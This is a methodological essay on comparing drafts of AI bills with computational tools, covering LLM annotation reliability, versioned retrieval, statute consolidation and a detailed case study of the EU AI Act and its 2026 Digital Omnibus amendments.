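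The researchers also ran the program on 883 US government documents from the AGORA archive and assigned each to its highest-scoring goal. Two commercial language models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, produced similar totals for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but they divided documents differently between safety and national security. Similar totals are weak evidence of accuracy, because two programs can each put 200 documents in a category without choosing the same ones. The researchers spot-checked the labels against AGORA's own tags but don't report how often the two agreed.

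The most important caveat is that the scores measure whether a topic is present, and can't distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts it or grants an exemption. "Developers with less than $1 billion in revenue are exempt from third-party audits" would probably match the audit item well. An amendment adding that sentence could therefore raise a bill's safety score while exempting most companies from audits.

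### Six commercial models on the same rubric

Carvão and colleagues gave the same rubrics to six commercial language models, which scored every item from 0 to 100. The models' scores were much more concentrated on each policy's main goal than the embedding program's were. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, the embedding program gave 50.31 for antitrust and 39.24 for industrial policy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 and 2.5, and Grok 4.1 gave 100 and 0. For the AI provisions of a US defense act, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored both antitrust and civil rights at 0. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 spread their scores more widely.

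Carvão and colleagues argue that the commercial models oversimplify policies that serve several goals, but in some cases those models may be closer to the truth than the embedding program. The embedding program gave the defense act 49.29 for antitrust, only 11 points below its score for national security, and it is hard to believe that the act is nearly as much about competition as about defense. The researchers acknowledge that embedding models compress similarities into a narrow range, and most of their scores fall between 40 and 65. They also used only one prompt, designed to resemble what a policy analyst might type, so better instructions might have changed the commercial models' scores.

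A score by itself doesn't show what changed between drafts. If a bill's safety score rises from 52 to 55, the new draft may have added a testing requirement or only a sentence that mentions testing. Comparing an embedding score for one draft with a language model's score for the next would be misleading.

### A pipeline for comparing drafts

Language models are better suited to narrow questions about a pair of clauses than to scoring whole bills. A careful comparison of two drafts could go as follows:

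1. *Align the clauses.* Split both drafts into clauses and pair each old clause with the most similar new one. Set aside identical pairs, and list clauses with no partner as added or deleted.
2. *Ask for a labeled change with evidence.* Give the model both clauses, the relevant definitions and the codebook. Ask whether the change makes the duty stricter, looser, neither or unclear, and require an exact quotation from each draft.
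3. *Check the quotations.* Use ordinary text search to confirm that each quotation appears in the draft it supposedly comes from.
4. *Compare with human coding.* Have people code a random sample of the same pairs without seeing the model's labels.

For an invented clause on audits, the model's answer might look like this:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Old draft | "shall retain an independent auditor each year" |
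| New draft | "may retain an independent auditor" |
| What changed | Yearly duty becomes an option |
| Label | Looser |

The search in step 3 catches invented quotations and real ones that the model attributes to the wrong draft, but it can't catch genuine quotations that don't support the label. Another quick check is to swap the drafts and ask again. If the model calls the change "looser" in both orders, its label doesn't show which draft is looser.

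*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a way to compare a contract with its template. Software splits the template into key concepts, and a language model decides whether the contract entails each one. A researcher could similarly turn an old draft of a bill into statements such as "every large developer must hire an auditor" and ask whether each still holds in the new draft. This would help catch changes to a requirement that come from elsewhere in the bill, such as a new definition of "large developer". *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool with a library of 3,653 documents, including bill versions. It answers questions with numbered citations to a bill's passages, which makes the answers easier to check.

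No study among these has tested the whole pipeline on AI bills, but researchers have tested several of its parts on other laws.

### Keeping the versions apart

Many tools answer questions about long documents with *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software uses embeddings to find the passages most similar to the question and gives only those to the language model. This works well for finding texts on a subject. Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, recommend it for finding articles on a policy issue without a series of keyword searches.

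Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using retrieved chunks of text, works badly on versions of the same law. The versions are so similar that a question about one brings up chunks from all of them. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VersionRAG* with 547 questions about 355 versions of five UK Acts. The standard method answered between 20.7 and 26.0 percent correctly, depending on the language model. When the software labeled each chunk with its version and searched only chunks from the relevant versions, accuracy rose to between 64.5 and 70.4 percent.

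Some questions remain difficult because the answer isn't in any single version. If an exemption is missing from the 2019 text of an Act and present in the 2020 text, neither text records that Parliament added it. The researchers therefore had the software compare consecutive versions in advance and store a description of each change. Overall accuracy rose further, to between 67.6 and 74.8 percent, but accuracy on questions about changes was still only 47 to 70 percent.

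These four language models were fairly small, and the weakest gained the least from the stored changes, so stronger models would probably do better. An AI model wrote the questions, and no legal practitioner reviewed them. Whatever the exact scores, a researcher should give the model both versions of a clause, clearly labeled, instead of uploading every draft and asking what changed.

Stuhlmann and colleagues also used software manuals to test what happens when versions are missing, a common problem with bills that committees rewrite in private. With only 26 percent of the versions left, the system's accuracy in identifying the exact version where a feature first appeared fell from 82.2 percent to 19.6 percent. It still placed the feature between the right two remaining versions 85 percent of the time. Missing drafts of a bill similarly make it harder to date an amendment, but the published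 drafts still show which two stages it came between.

### Applying amendments to statutes

When a bill consists of instructions for editing an existing law, a researcher needs the amended text before making any comparison. In *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to produce this text. They tested it on 908 changes to paragraphs of four German laws: the civil, criminal and commercial codes and the income tax act.

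The model's amended texts were 93 to 99 percent similar to the real amended laws by automatic measures, but only 50.3 percent matched exactly, ignoring spacing. The exact-match rate was 75.93 percent for the criminal code and 30.16 percent for the tax act, where errors in extracting text from PDFs reduced accuracy the most. In 117 cases the model had to apply a chain of amendments, averaging 2.79 each, and only 20.51 percent of the final texts matched exactly. This is roughly the rate expected if each step had an even chance of going wrong, since 0.5 to the power of 2.79 is about 14 percent.

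A legal expert then graded 100 of the imperfect texts by how much the errors would matter if the text were law:

| Effect of the errors | Texts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Cosmetic, or almost no change in meaning | 27 |
| Limited or technical | 24 |
| Material change within the section | 36 |
| Major change, or one that affects people's rights | 12 |

The most serious errors include replacing "must" with "may" or "and" with "or". Nearly half of the imperfect texts contained at least a material error. If these 100 are typical of single amendments, the model got the law materially wrong about a quarter of the time, even though its similarity scores were nearly perfect.

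GPT-4.1-mini is now an old model, and a current one would very likely make fewer mistakes. High similarity would still not guarantee a correct result, because a one-word error in a long paragraph hardly affects the score. Hand-written rules can do better than a language model when the source files are clean. Prior and colleagues describe a Japanese system from 2008 that applied amendments with 99.47 percent accuracy using sixteen text patterns. A similar system for Greek law, which had to work from inconsistent PDFs, initially reached 37.1 percent. It makes sense to use rules for simple strike-and-insert instructions and a language model for those the rules can't interpret.

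### Guessing the reason for a law

A researcher might also want the pipeline to explain why lawmakers made a change. Lucau and Voicu (2026) tested something close to this in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* They used 15 Romanian law proposals, each with an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. They gave six language models a description of the legal changes and asked them to write the most likely memorandum. Another language model then graded how close each answer was to the official one, on a scale from 1 to 5.

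GPT-5-chat, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6, and three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. These scores are less impressive than they look because the grader never gave less than 3 and tended to reward longer answers. The descriptions also included a summary of each proposal's new elements, which may have hinted at the reasons.

The models' scores also depended on the kind of law. They averaged 4.53 on proposals that carried out EU directives or changed procedures, where the reasons are nearly always the same, and 3.93 on the hardest proposals, which included one to reserve money for a particular religious institution. For these, the models wrote plausible reasons with no basis in the actual politics. Claude Haiku often identified the right kinds of argument but gave wrong dates and invented article numbers.

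This is a serious problem for research on AI bills, because the interesting amendments are usually the politically unusual ones. If a committee drops an audit requirement from an AI bill, a model can easily write that the committee wanted to reduce burdens on small businesses. That might be true, or the chair might have traded the requirement for a vote on something else. The explanation would sound equally reasonable either way. Even a perfect score on this test would only show that a model had reproduced the official reasons.

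Lucau and Voicu also found essentially no correlation (−0.04) between the grades and cosine similarity. This is another reason not to use embedding similarity to judge whether a legal explanation is right.

### How the choice of model changes the finding

Language models do much better at applying a codebook. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated coding tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts in each. The three researchers and 13 language models, the newest being GPT-5.5, coded the texts independently. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but works for more than two coders.

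In the seven studies where people agreed more, the human coders' average agreement with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. In the other seven studies, the humans averaged 0.28 with each other, and the same models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The models also disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that people disagreed on.

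Nakamura and colleagues conclude that unclear texts and codebooks cause much of the disagreement. For one study, they wrote a clearer codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases, and agreement between the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models improved too, though two small ones got worse, perhaps because the instructions were longer. Researchers coding bills can therefore use disagreement between models to find clauses the codebook handles badly. But the human coders had no training or practice on these tasks, so these results don't show that models match an experienced legal coding team.

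Some clauses will stay ambiguous however good the codebook is. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a label on them:

$$\frac{L}{N}\le\theta\le\frac{L+U}{N}$$

where $\theta$ is the true share of changes that loosen a bill, $N$ is the number of changes, $L$ is the number that clearly loosen it, and $U$ is the number that careful readers could code either way. If 30 of 100 changes are clearly looser and 20 are ambiguous, the share is between 30 and 50 percent.

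Language model labels that usually agree with human labels can still lead to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 language models to label texts for 37 social science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. A similar hypothesis about AI bills would be that Republican amendments loosen duties more often than Democratic ones. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, judged against human labels. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion was 5 percent for detecting humor and over 65 percent for some models on ideology and framing, the kind of judgment that studies of risk framing need.

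Prompt wording explained less than 1 percent of the variation in risk, so no style of prompt was reliably safer. But a small change in wording could still reverse the result for a particular hypothesis. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, the researchers could produce a false "significant" difference for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and reverse the direction of 68.3 percent of the real differences. Someone who wanted to show that a party had weakened AI bills could probably find a model and prompt that produced this result, and readers would see only the analysis that was published.

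Baumann and colleagues' results seem to clash with Nakamura and colleagues' because the two studies measure different things. Baumann and colleagues treat human labels as correct, so some of the conclusions they count as wrong may come from ambiguous texts. They also used older models. However, small errors in the same direction can still change a comparison between groups, even when a model agrees with people on most texts. If a model slightly overuses the label "looser" for amendments about small businesses, and one party writes more of those amendments, that party will appear to loosen more bills. Researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, and report every combination they tried.

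### Correcting the total with a human sample

Researchers can reduce this problem with a method called *design-based supervised learning*, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) proposed for social science. A model labels every text, people label a random sample, and the errors in the sample are used to correct the total. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, give the corrected value for each text as

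$$\tilde{Y}_i=\hat{g}_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat{g}_i)$$

where $\hat{g}_i$ is the prediction based on the model's label, $Y_i$ is the human label, $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the text had of entering the sample. Texts outside the sample keep their prediction. Each text in the sample also stands in for similar texts that nobody checked, so its error counts $1/\pi_i$ times.

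Suppose a model labels 1,000 changes to AI bills and calls 300 of them looser. People code a random 100, so the sampling probability $\pi$ is 0.1. In that sample, the model called 33 changes looser and the people called 27, so the model overcounted by 6. Each sampled change represents ten, so the corrected total is 300 − 60, or 240. The estimate is 24 percent, compared with 30 percent from the model alone and 27 percent from the human sample alone.

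Combining the two sources also makes the estimate more precise. If the model wrongly labeled 8 changes in the sample as looser and missed 2, the corrected figure would have a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for the 100 human labels alone. This advantage shrinks as the model becomes less accurate.

The sample has to be random, with known probabilities. If people checked only the changes that looked difficult, the model would appear worse than it is and the correction would be too large. Researchers can check a larger share of the rare or difficult cases if they set the probabilities in advance. For example, they might check half of the changes that the model labels as exemptions and a twentieth of the rest, then use 0.5 and 0.05 in the formula.

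Baumann and colleagues found that corrections like this brought false positives down to the intended rate but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent for mixing human and model labels without a correction. A small human-coded sample may be the better choice when an error would be embarrassing.

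The basic formula also assumes that the human labels are right. To address this, Chew and Williams have two people code the sample and an expert decide the final labels for a random part of it. They use the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, then use those to correct the model's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using only the expert's labels, provided that the coders' labels were informative. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists dsl, a free package for the statistics program R that carries out the standard correction.

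These methods correct totals and comparisons between groups. They can't show whether the model labeled a particular clause correctly, so they are most useful for studies of hundreds of bills. If a single AI bill has 60 changed clauses, a person can read them all in an afternoon, and the model's labels mainly help decide which to read first.

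## A worked case: the EU AI Act and its 2026 amendments

Researchers who study one law instead of hundreds of bills can check the software's results by reading the drafts themselves. The EU AI Act is well suited to this because EU institutions have drafted it twice, first to adopt it between 2021 and 2024, and then to amend it through the Digital Omnibus on AI between November 2025 and July 2026.

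Nobody appears to have published a computational comparison of either set of drafts. Carvão and colleagues scored only the adopted Act, and *Taxonomy to Regulation* compared the Commission's proposal with the final draft but skipped the texts in between. The closest equivalent for 2026 is the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reprints the Act with added words in green and deleted words in red. What the other methods would report can only be inferred from how they work.

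### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, and the Council agreed on its own text on 6 December 2022. Members of the European Parliament tabled about 3,000 amendments in committee before Parliament adopted its position, with 771 amendments, on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act became law in June 2024.

The tabled amendments are better evidence of what individual members wanted than any of the drafts, because each one lists its sponsors. But they are harder to trace, because political groups usually merge many of them into a few compromises. A program that searched the adopted position for a member's exact words would often find nothing, even if the substance of the member's amendment had been adopted.

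The Act also grew between drafts, from 85 articles and 89 recitals to 113 articles and 180 recitals. Because the recitals, which explain the law, grew faster than the articles, a word count over the whole text gives more weight to explanation in the final version than in the first. Some articles were also renumbered. Article 52 of the proposal required companies to tell people when they were talking to a machine, and this rule is now in Article 50. A program that paired articles by number would compare the old Article 52 with the new one, which covers the procedure for classifying the most powerful AI models.

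The size of an edit reveals little about its effect, as the changes to the definition of an AI system show. The Commission defined AI as software developed with techniques from a list of machine learning, logic-based and statistical methods. Many ordinary programs use statistics, so this could have covered a great deal of software. The Council dropped statistics and added that an AI system "infers" how to reach its objectives. Parliament dropped the list and defined AI as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy. The final definition combines Parliament's opening with the Council's "infers".

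Turning Parliament's 35-word definition into the final one takes 17 word edits. Five of the inserted words, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", exclude nothing, because a system that doesn't adapt also qualifies. Inserting "infers" counts as only one of the 17 edits, but it changes the definition much more, because it separates AI from software that only carries out rules people wrote.

A researcher comparing only the three institutions' drafts would also misidentify the source of the wording. None of the drafts contains the phrase "from the input it receives", so it would seem to have come from the trilogue. But 30 consecutive words of the final definition match the definition that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, updated in November 2023, a month before the deal. Text-reuse software would find this match if the researcher included the OECD's text. The EU takes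 part in the OECD's work, so it may also have influenced the OECD's definition.

The rules for general-purpose AI changed names as well as content:

| Text | Term | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | None | None |
| Council, 2022 | "General purpose AI system" | Some of the high-risk rules, after the Commission had adapted them |
| Parliament, 2023 | "Foundation model" | Reduce foreseeable risks, check training data, register the model |
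| Act, 2024 | "General-purpose AI model" | Documentation and a summary of training data; also testing and incident reports for models with "systemic risk" |

A chart of the term "foundation model" would show its use surging in 2023 and then disappearing, although the final Act regulates these models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models", in more detail than Parliament's text did. The hyphen also matters, because some programs treat "general-purpose" as one word and "general purpose" as two.

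The Council adopted its draft six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but governments had been negotiating the draft's articles on general-purpose AI for months. This is evidence that ChatGPT alone did not cause the new rules, though someone who had only the first and last texts might conclude that it did. ChatGPT probably did affect later changes, including the category of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that was in neither the Council's text nor Parliament's.

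### The Digital Omnibus and its drafts

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, and national ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary.

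Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to the EEAS. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the resulting law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. Most of the high-risk rules had been due to take effect that day, but the Omnibus postponed them.

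This time researchers don't need a leak to see the negotiators' comparison table. The Council of the EU's version of 8 May sets out the Commission's proposal, Parliament's and the Council's positions, and the draft agreement side by side over 228 pages. It is the best single source for comparing the drafts, but most passages appear four times, so a word count of the whole file means very little. The agreement column also isn't the final law, and it contains working notes, such as a request for the Commission to suggest drafting. Its title names two laws that the Omnibus would amend, while the title that Parliament approved in June adds a third, the EU's regulation on machinery.

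The text that Parliament approved, which the Council of the EU circulated on 17 June, shows additions to the Commission's proposal in bold italics and puts a small black symbol wherever negotiators deleted something. It omits the deleted words, so a researcher needs the proposal to find them. The same document lists 14 amendments from two right-wing groups, the Patriots for Europe and the European Conservatives and Reformists. Parliament would have voted on them only if it had first accepted a procedural motion. It adopted none of them, so a diff of the successive drafts wouldn't show that they existed.

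### The postponed dates

The two-word edit described earlier changed the old law's start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus also moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

The comparison with the Commission's proposal looks completely different. The proposal already contained both of the new dates, but as deadlines. The Commission would decide when enough technical standards and guidance were available, and the rules for stand-alone systems would apply six months after that decision, or on 2 December 2027 if that came first. In other words, the starting date would have been

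$$T=\min(t+6\text{ months},\ 2\text{ December }2027)$$

where $t$ is the date of the Commission's decision. Parliament and the Council both removed this mechanism and kept the deadline as a fixed date.

A diff from the proposal to the final text would therefore show a large deletion and no new date. $T$ can never be later than 2 December 2027, so the fixed date gives companies at least as much time as the proposal did. A coder might still label the change "stricter" because the companies lost a flexible arrangement. Under the proposal, if the Commission had made its decision on the day the Omnibus took effect, the rules would have applied from late January 2027, about ten months before the fixed date. The standards were running late, so the real difference would probably have been smaller.

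The change also removed the Commission's power to bring the date forward. Clause coding would record this if the codebook had a field for who decides.

Software could easily misread these changes because converting the table to plain text removes the strikethrough, as it did with the Council's February draft. The extracted agreement column then includes both the mechanism and the fixed dates, so a language model might reasonably but wrongly report that the rules apply on a fixed date unless the Commission acts sooner.

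The same part of the table has an example of moved text. Parliament had added a recital asking the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time. The agreement column marks this recital as "deleted", which suggests that Parliament's text was dropped, but all 52 words reappear at the end of the previous recital. Levenshtein's method would count 104 edits (52 deletions and 52 insertions), while a method that recognizes moved text would count one.

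### Duties that the proposal would have removed

The Act lets developers decide that an AI system used in a sensitive area, such as hiring or education, isn't high-risk if it does nothing that poses a significant risk. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed to keep the documentation requirement and abolish the registration requirement, arguing that registering systems that weren't high-risk was a disproportionate burden.

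Parliament and the Council of the EU both refused. The Council's February working draft calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". According to A&O Shearman, the final law keeps the duty to register and simplifies what developers must submit.

Comparing the old Act with the amended one shows almost none of this. The paragraph that requires registration is the same in both, and the only visible change is a shorter list of information in an annex. A researcher would see a small simplification and have no reason to suspect that the whole duty had been at risk. Osborne Clarke's colored version has the same limit because it compares only the old and new law.

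The negotiators' table shows the dispute, but in a way that could confuse a program. The Commission's column abolishes the duty with the words "in Article 49, paragraph 2 is deleted". The columns for Parliament and the agreement say only "deleted", which means that the Commission's deletion is dropped and the duty survives. The Council's column repeats the Commission's wording, presumably struck through, since the Council wanted to keep the duty. The word "deleted" therefore appears in all four columns of the extracted text, although only the Commission's version removes the duty.

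This episode is unusually good evidence about priorities. The Council and Parliament rejected a specific saving for companies while accepting others in the same proposal, which readers could not learn from the final text.

The duty to teach staff about AI took a similar path, with a less clear result:

| Text | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Act, 2024 | AI developers and the organizations that use AI | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff know enough about AI |
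| Commission | Commission and member states | Encourage companies to take such measures |
| Council | Commission and member states | Encourage companies to take such measures |
| Parliament | Developers and users of AI | Take measures to support better AI knowledge |
| Agreement | Developers and users of AI | Take measures to support AI knowledge, with no particular level guaranteed |

Counting "shall" and "AI literacy" would miss the important change, because both appear in every version. The Commission's proposal moves the AI literacy duty from companies to public authorities, which a parser that recorded the subject of each sentence would catch. The final version is looser than the 2024 Act but stricter than the proposal.

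### Provisions that first appeared in trilogue

Some parts of the final law were in no institution's public position. A&O Shearman lists several provisions that it says emerged this way, beginning with a ban on "nudifier" systems, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. The negotiators' table shows that the list is partly wrong:

| Provision | In Parliament's position? | In the Council's position? |
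|---|---|---|
| Ban on nudifier systems | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed duty to help a company that turns an AI system into a high-risk one | Yes | No |
| Reuse of data protection assessments in fundamental rights assessments | Yes | No |
| Narrower definition of "safety component" | Similar idea, different words | No |
| Written agreements with suppliers, now naming AI models | No | No |
| Power to limit duties for regulated products | No | No |

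Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, had also listed the ban on explicit deepfakes among the key points of the two negotiating positions in March. The mistake probably came from comparing the final text with the Commission's proposal. The ban wasn't in that proposal, so the comparison can't show whether the Council and Parliament brought the ban to the talks or the negotiators came up with it there.

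The 2026 amendments add only two words to the rule requiring developers of high-risk systems to sign written agreements with their suppliers. They insert "AI model" into the list of things that a company might supply, and even this may only clarify the rule, because the paragraph in the 2024 Act already had a special provision for general-purpose models. A diff against the mandates shows an entirely new paragraph, because the agreement column contains the full text and the other three columns are blank. For companies, the relevant comparison is with the existing law.

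The nudifier ban changed in trilogue in a way that A&O Shearman's list doesn't make clear. Parliament's version exempted companies with "effective" safety measures, and the Council's also required "effective" measures, but the agreement requires "reasonable and adequate" ones. This probably makes it easier for a company to defend itself after someone gets past its safeguards, much as "reasonable care" would have in California's SB 1047. The text still requires the measures to "reliably prevent" the images, so a court could read it strictly. No public document in the sequence explains the new wording.

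That kind of result differs from a compromise between two numbers. On the rule that AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark, the Council wanted to give systems already on the market six more months, and Parliament wanted to give them three. The final text gives them four. Neither side proposed four months, but it falls between their positions, so it needs no special explanation.

The most important new provision is probably the one on regulated products. Parliament had wanted to remove a long list of products, such as toys and lifts, from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk rules and regulate their AI through product-specific laws. The negotiators did this only for machinery. For the other products, they added a paragraph of about 130 words under which the Act's requirements "may be limited" where product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2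 August 2027 to specify which requirements can be limited and for which systems.

Each method would have trouble with this paragraph. It uses "protection" twice, so a word count would suggest slightly more emphasis on protecting people. The rules that Vannoni and colleagues used would record a duty because the Commission "shall adopt" the detailed measures, although the effect is to let the Commission relax duties on companies. A careful reader would do better but still couldn't judge how much the paragraph weakens the Act, because that depends on measures the Commission has yet to adopt.

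The new definition of "safety component" has a more immediate effect. It adds 30 words stating that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The accompanying recital excludes AI that only improves convenience or efficiency. Fewer systems will therefore count as high-risk, and companies that make the excluded systems will be exempt from many duties whose wording hasn't changed.

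### Simplification, late standards or deregulation

The institutions describe the Omnibus as simplification. The European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the measures as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions and risk-based approach. The Parliamentary Research Service similarly describes the wider package as a way to make digital laws simpler and more effective and to save businesses money.

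The law's recitals give a second explanation. Companies were supposed to be able to comply with the high-risk rules by following technical standards, but the standards weren't ready, and neither were many of the national authorities. This is a convincing reason for moving the dates, but it doesn't explain why the Commission wanted to abolish registration or weaken the literacy duty, which don't depend on standards.

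The recital that gives this explanation is identical in all four columns of the negotiators' table, even though the institutions disagreed about registration, literacy and regulated products. A language model used to infer each institution's aims from the opening recitals would have produced the same aims for all of them.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with tech companies' positions and see the changes as deregulation. The Council and Parliament rejected the proposal's looser provisions on registration and literacy, but the final law is looser than the proposal in other places, including the power to limit duties for products. The final law therefore also gives some support to the groups' view.

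Reporters in Brussels saw the governments resisting the Commission's plans. Stieffatre's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reported that the Council was moving toward a stricter text than the Commission's and risked undermining the attempt to simplify the rules. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* described the Council's position as restraining the Commission's ambitions.

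Raposo (2026) criticizes the changes from the other direction in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act overregulates, that the amendments are more cosmetic than real, and that the EU has only gained time. Philip Haynes, a public policy professor writing in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, takes a milder view and attributes the changes to a growing political debate about balancing innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

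Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different pairs of texts. Compared with the 2024 Act, the final law is mostly looser, with later dates, fewer safety components, a weaker literacy duty and a shorter registration form. The main exception is the ban on nudifier systems and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, which applies from 2 December 2026. Compared with the Commission's proposal, the final law is stricter on registration, literacy and nudifiers, and looser on dates and products. A single "strictness" score reported without its baseline could therefore support either side.

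Raposo's point is harder to test with any of these methods, because whether a 16-month delay is cosmetic depends on what the EU does with the time. The text is the same whether the standards arrive in 2027 or the Commission asks for another postponement.

### What each method would report

No study has run these four methods on the drafts, so every entry below is based on reasoning. They assume clean texts and a language model that is given only the two versions named in the first column.

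| Change | Word count | Diff | Clause coding | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI, Parliament's text to the 2024 Act | One new use of "infers" | 17 edits, unranked | Different test for what the Act covers | Probably identifies "infers" as important; may overrate "adaptiveness" |
| General-purpose AI, 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act | A new term, from zero to many uses | A whole new chapter | New duties, sorted by type of model | A good summary; may credit ChatGPT without evidence |
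| High-risk dates, Omnibus proposal to final law | Fewer mentions of standards | A large deletion and no new date | Commission loses the power to set an earlier date | Could answer "stricter" or "looser" |
| Registration, old law to new law | Almost nothing | Cuts to a list in an annex | Same duty, less information to submit | "Simplified", with no sign of the attempted deletion |
| AI literacy, Omnibus proposal to final law | Almost nothing | A moderate number of edits | Duty returns from governments to companies | Probably correct |
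| Nudifier safeguards, Council's position to final law | Almost nothing | "Effective" replaced, among other edits | Standard probably looser | May call it a clarification |
| Limits on duties for products, old law to new law | Slightly more "protection" | About 130 new words | New power for the Commission, of unknown size | May repeat the assurance that protection won't fall |

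## From changed wording to priorities and intent

Even a perfect record of how the AI Act's wording changed wouldn't show that the EU now cares less about the risks of AI. Someone who draws that kind of conclusion from a text relies on four premises:

1. The share of a bill's text about a subject tracks how much of the lawmakers' agenda the subject takes up.
2. Subjects that take up more of the agenda have higher priority.
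3. A change between drafts reflects a change of mind.
4. The legislature has an intent that the drafts can reveal.

A researcher who is 80 percent sure of each of the four premises, assuming the previous ones hold, should be only about 41 percent sure of all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Some conclusions need fewer premises, though. A study of one senator's priorities doesn't have to assume that the legislature as a whole has intentions, and a study that codes the duties in a bill doesn't depend on how much space each subject gets.

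### Space in manifestos and space in bills

The best argument for measuring how much space a text gives each issue comes from *saliency theory*, which political scientists developed to explain how parties compete. Budge (1992), in *Postwar Issues in 23 Democracies*, contrasts this theory, in which parties mostly emphasize different issues, with theories in which they confront each other over the same ones. In Basu and Knowles's (2018) summary, parties "talk past each other", each dwelling on the issues where it has an advantage so that voters will judge it on those. A party that expects to win votes on health care and lose them on crime will write a lot about health care and little about crime. The space a manifesto gives an issue is therefore a deliberate choice.

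Manifestos support only part of the theory. In the Austrian elections of 2002, 2006 and 2008, parties gave disproportionate space to the issues they "owned", but they also directly opposed each other on the same issues.

Length is a weaker sign of attention in bills than in manifestos. A party can write as much as it likes about an issue in a manifesto, but the length of a provision in a bill depends on existing law. According to *Responsibilities of the Legislative Drafter*, a page from the US Senate's drafting office, drafters must carefully relate each new measure to earlier ones. If a strong law already exists, a few words may be enough. Adding "or by an automated system" to a ban on hiring discrimination takes five words, while a new licensing scheme for AI models needs definitions, an application process and appeals. Short edits like this are normal. Cross (2025), in *The Amended Statute*,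 counts nearly half a million amendments to federal statutes since the founding and finds that Congress now makes more than 8,000 a year.

Drafters also add words that have no legal effect. Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, interviewed 137 congressional staff members, mostly lawyers who draft bills. Some said they deliberately repeat themselves to satisfy interested groups. A provision might cover every "medical service provider" and still name hospitals, so that hospitals can see they are included. An AI bill might name résumé-screening software for the same reason. The extra words are decent evidence that somebody cared about the subject.

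Large bills have many authors, which makes their proportions even harder to interpret. In the survey, 74 percent of staff said omnibus bills are less likely to be internally consistent than single-subject bills, and respondents described committees as "islands" with little communication between them. If one committee spells out its AI program in ten pages and another covers its own in one page by referring to existing rules, the difference in length may come entirely from drafting habits.

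### Long commissions and short duties

A good measure of attention can still be a bad measure of priority, because a priority shows in what a lawmaker will give up, and a provision's length has little to do with its cost. Here are two invented provisions:

| Provision | Words | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| "A developer shall retain an independent auditor each year" | 9 | $50 million (50 developers paying $1 million each) |
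| A 15-member AI study commission, with rules on appointments, quorums, travel and reports | 900 | $2 million |

The commission gets 100 times as many words, but the audits cost 25 times as much.

Cost estimates are better evidence of a sponsor's priorities than word counts, but they don't directly measure what the sponsor gives up. A sponsor may be happy to impose costs of $50 million a year on companies in another state. A provision may also look cheap because someone rewrote it to lower the bill's official budget estimate. According to Bressman and Gluck's second article on the survey (2014), staff said that this estimate has an enormous impact on a bill's wording.

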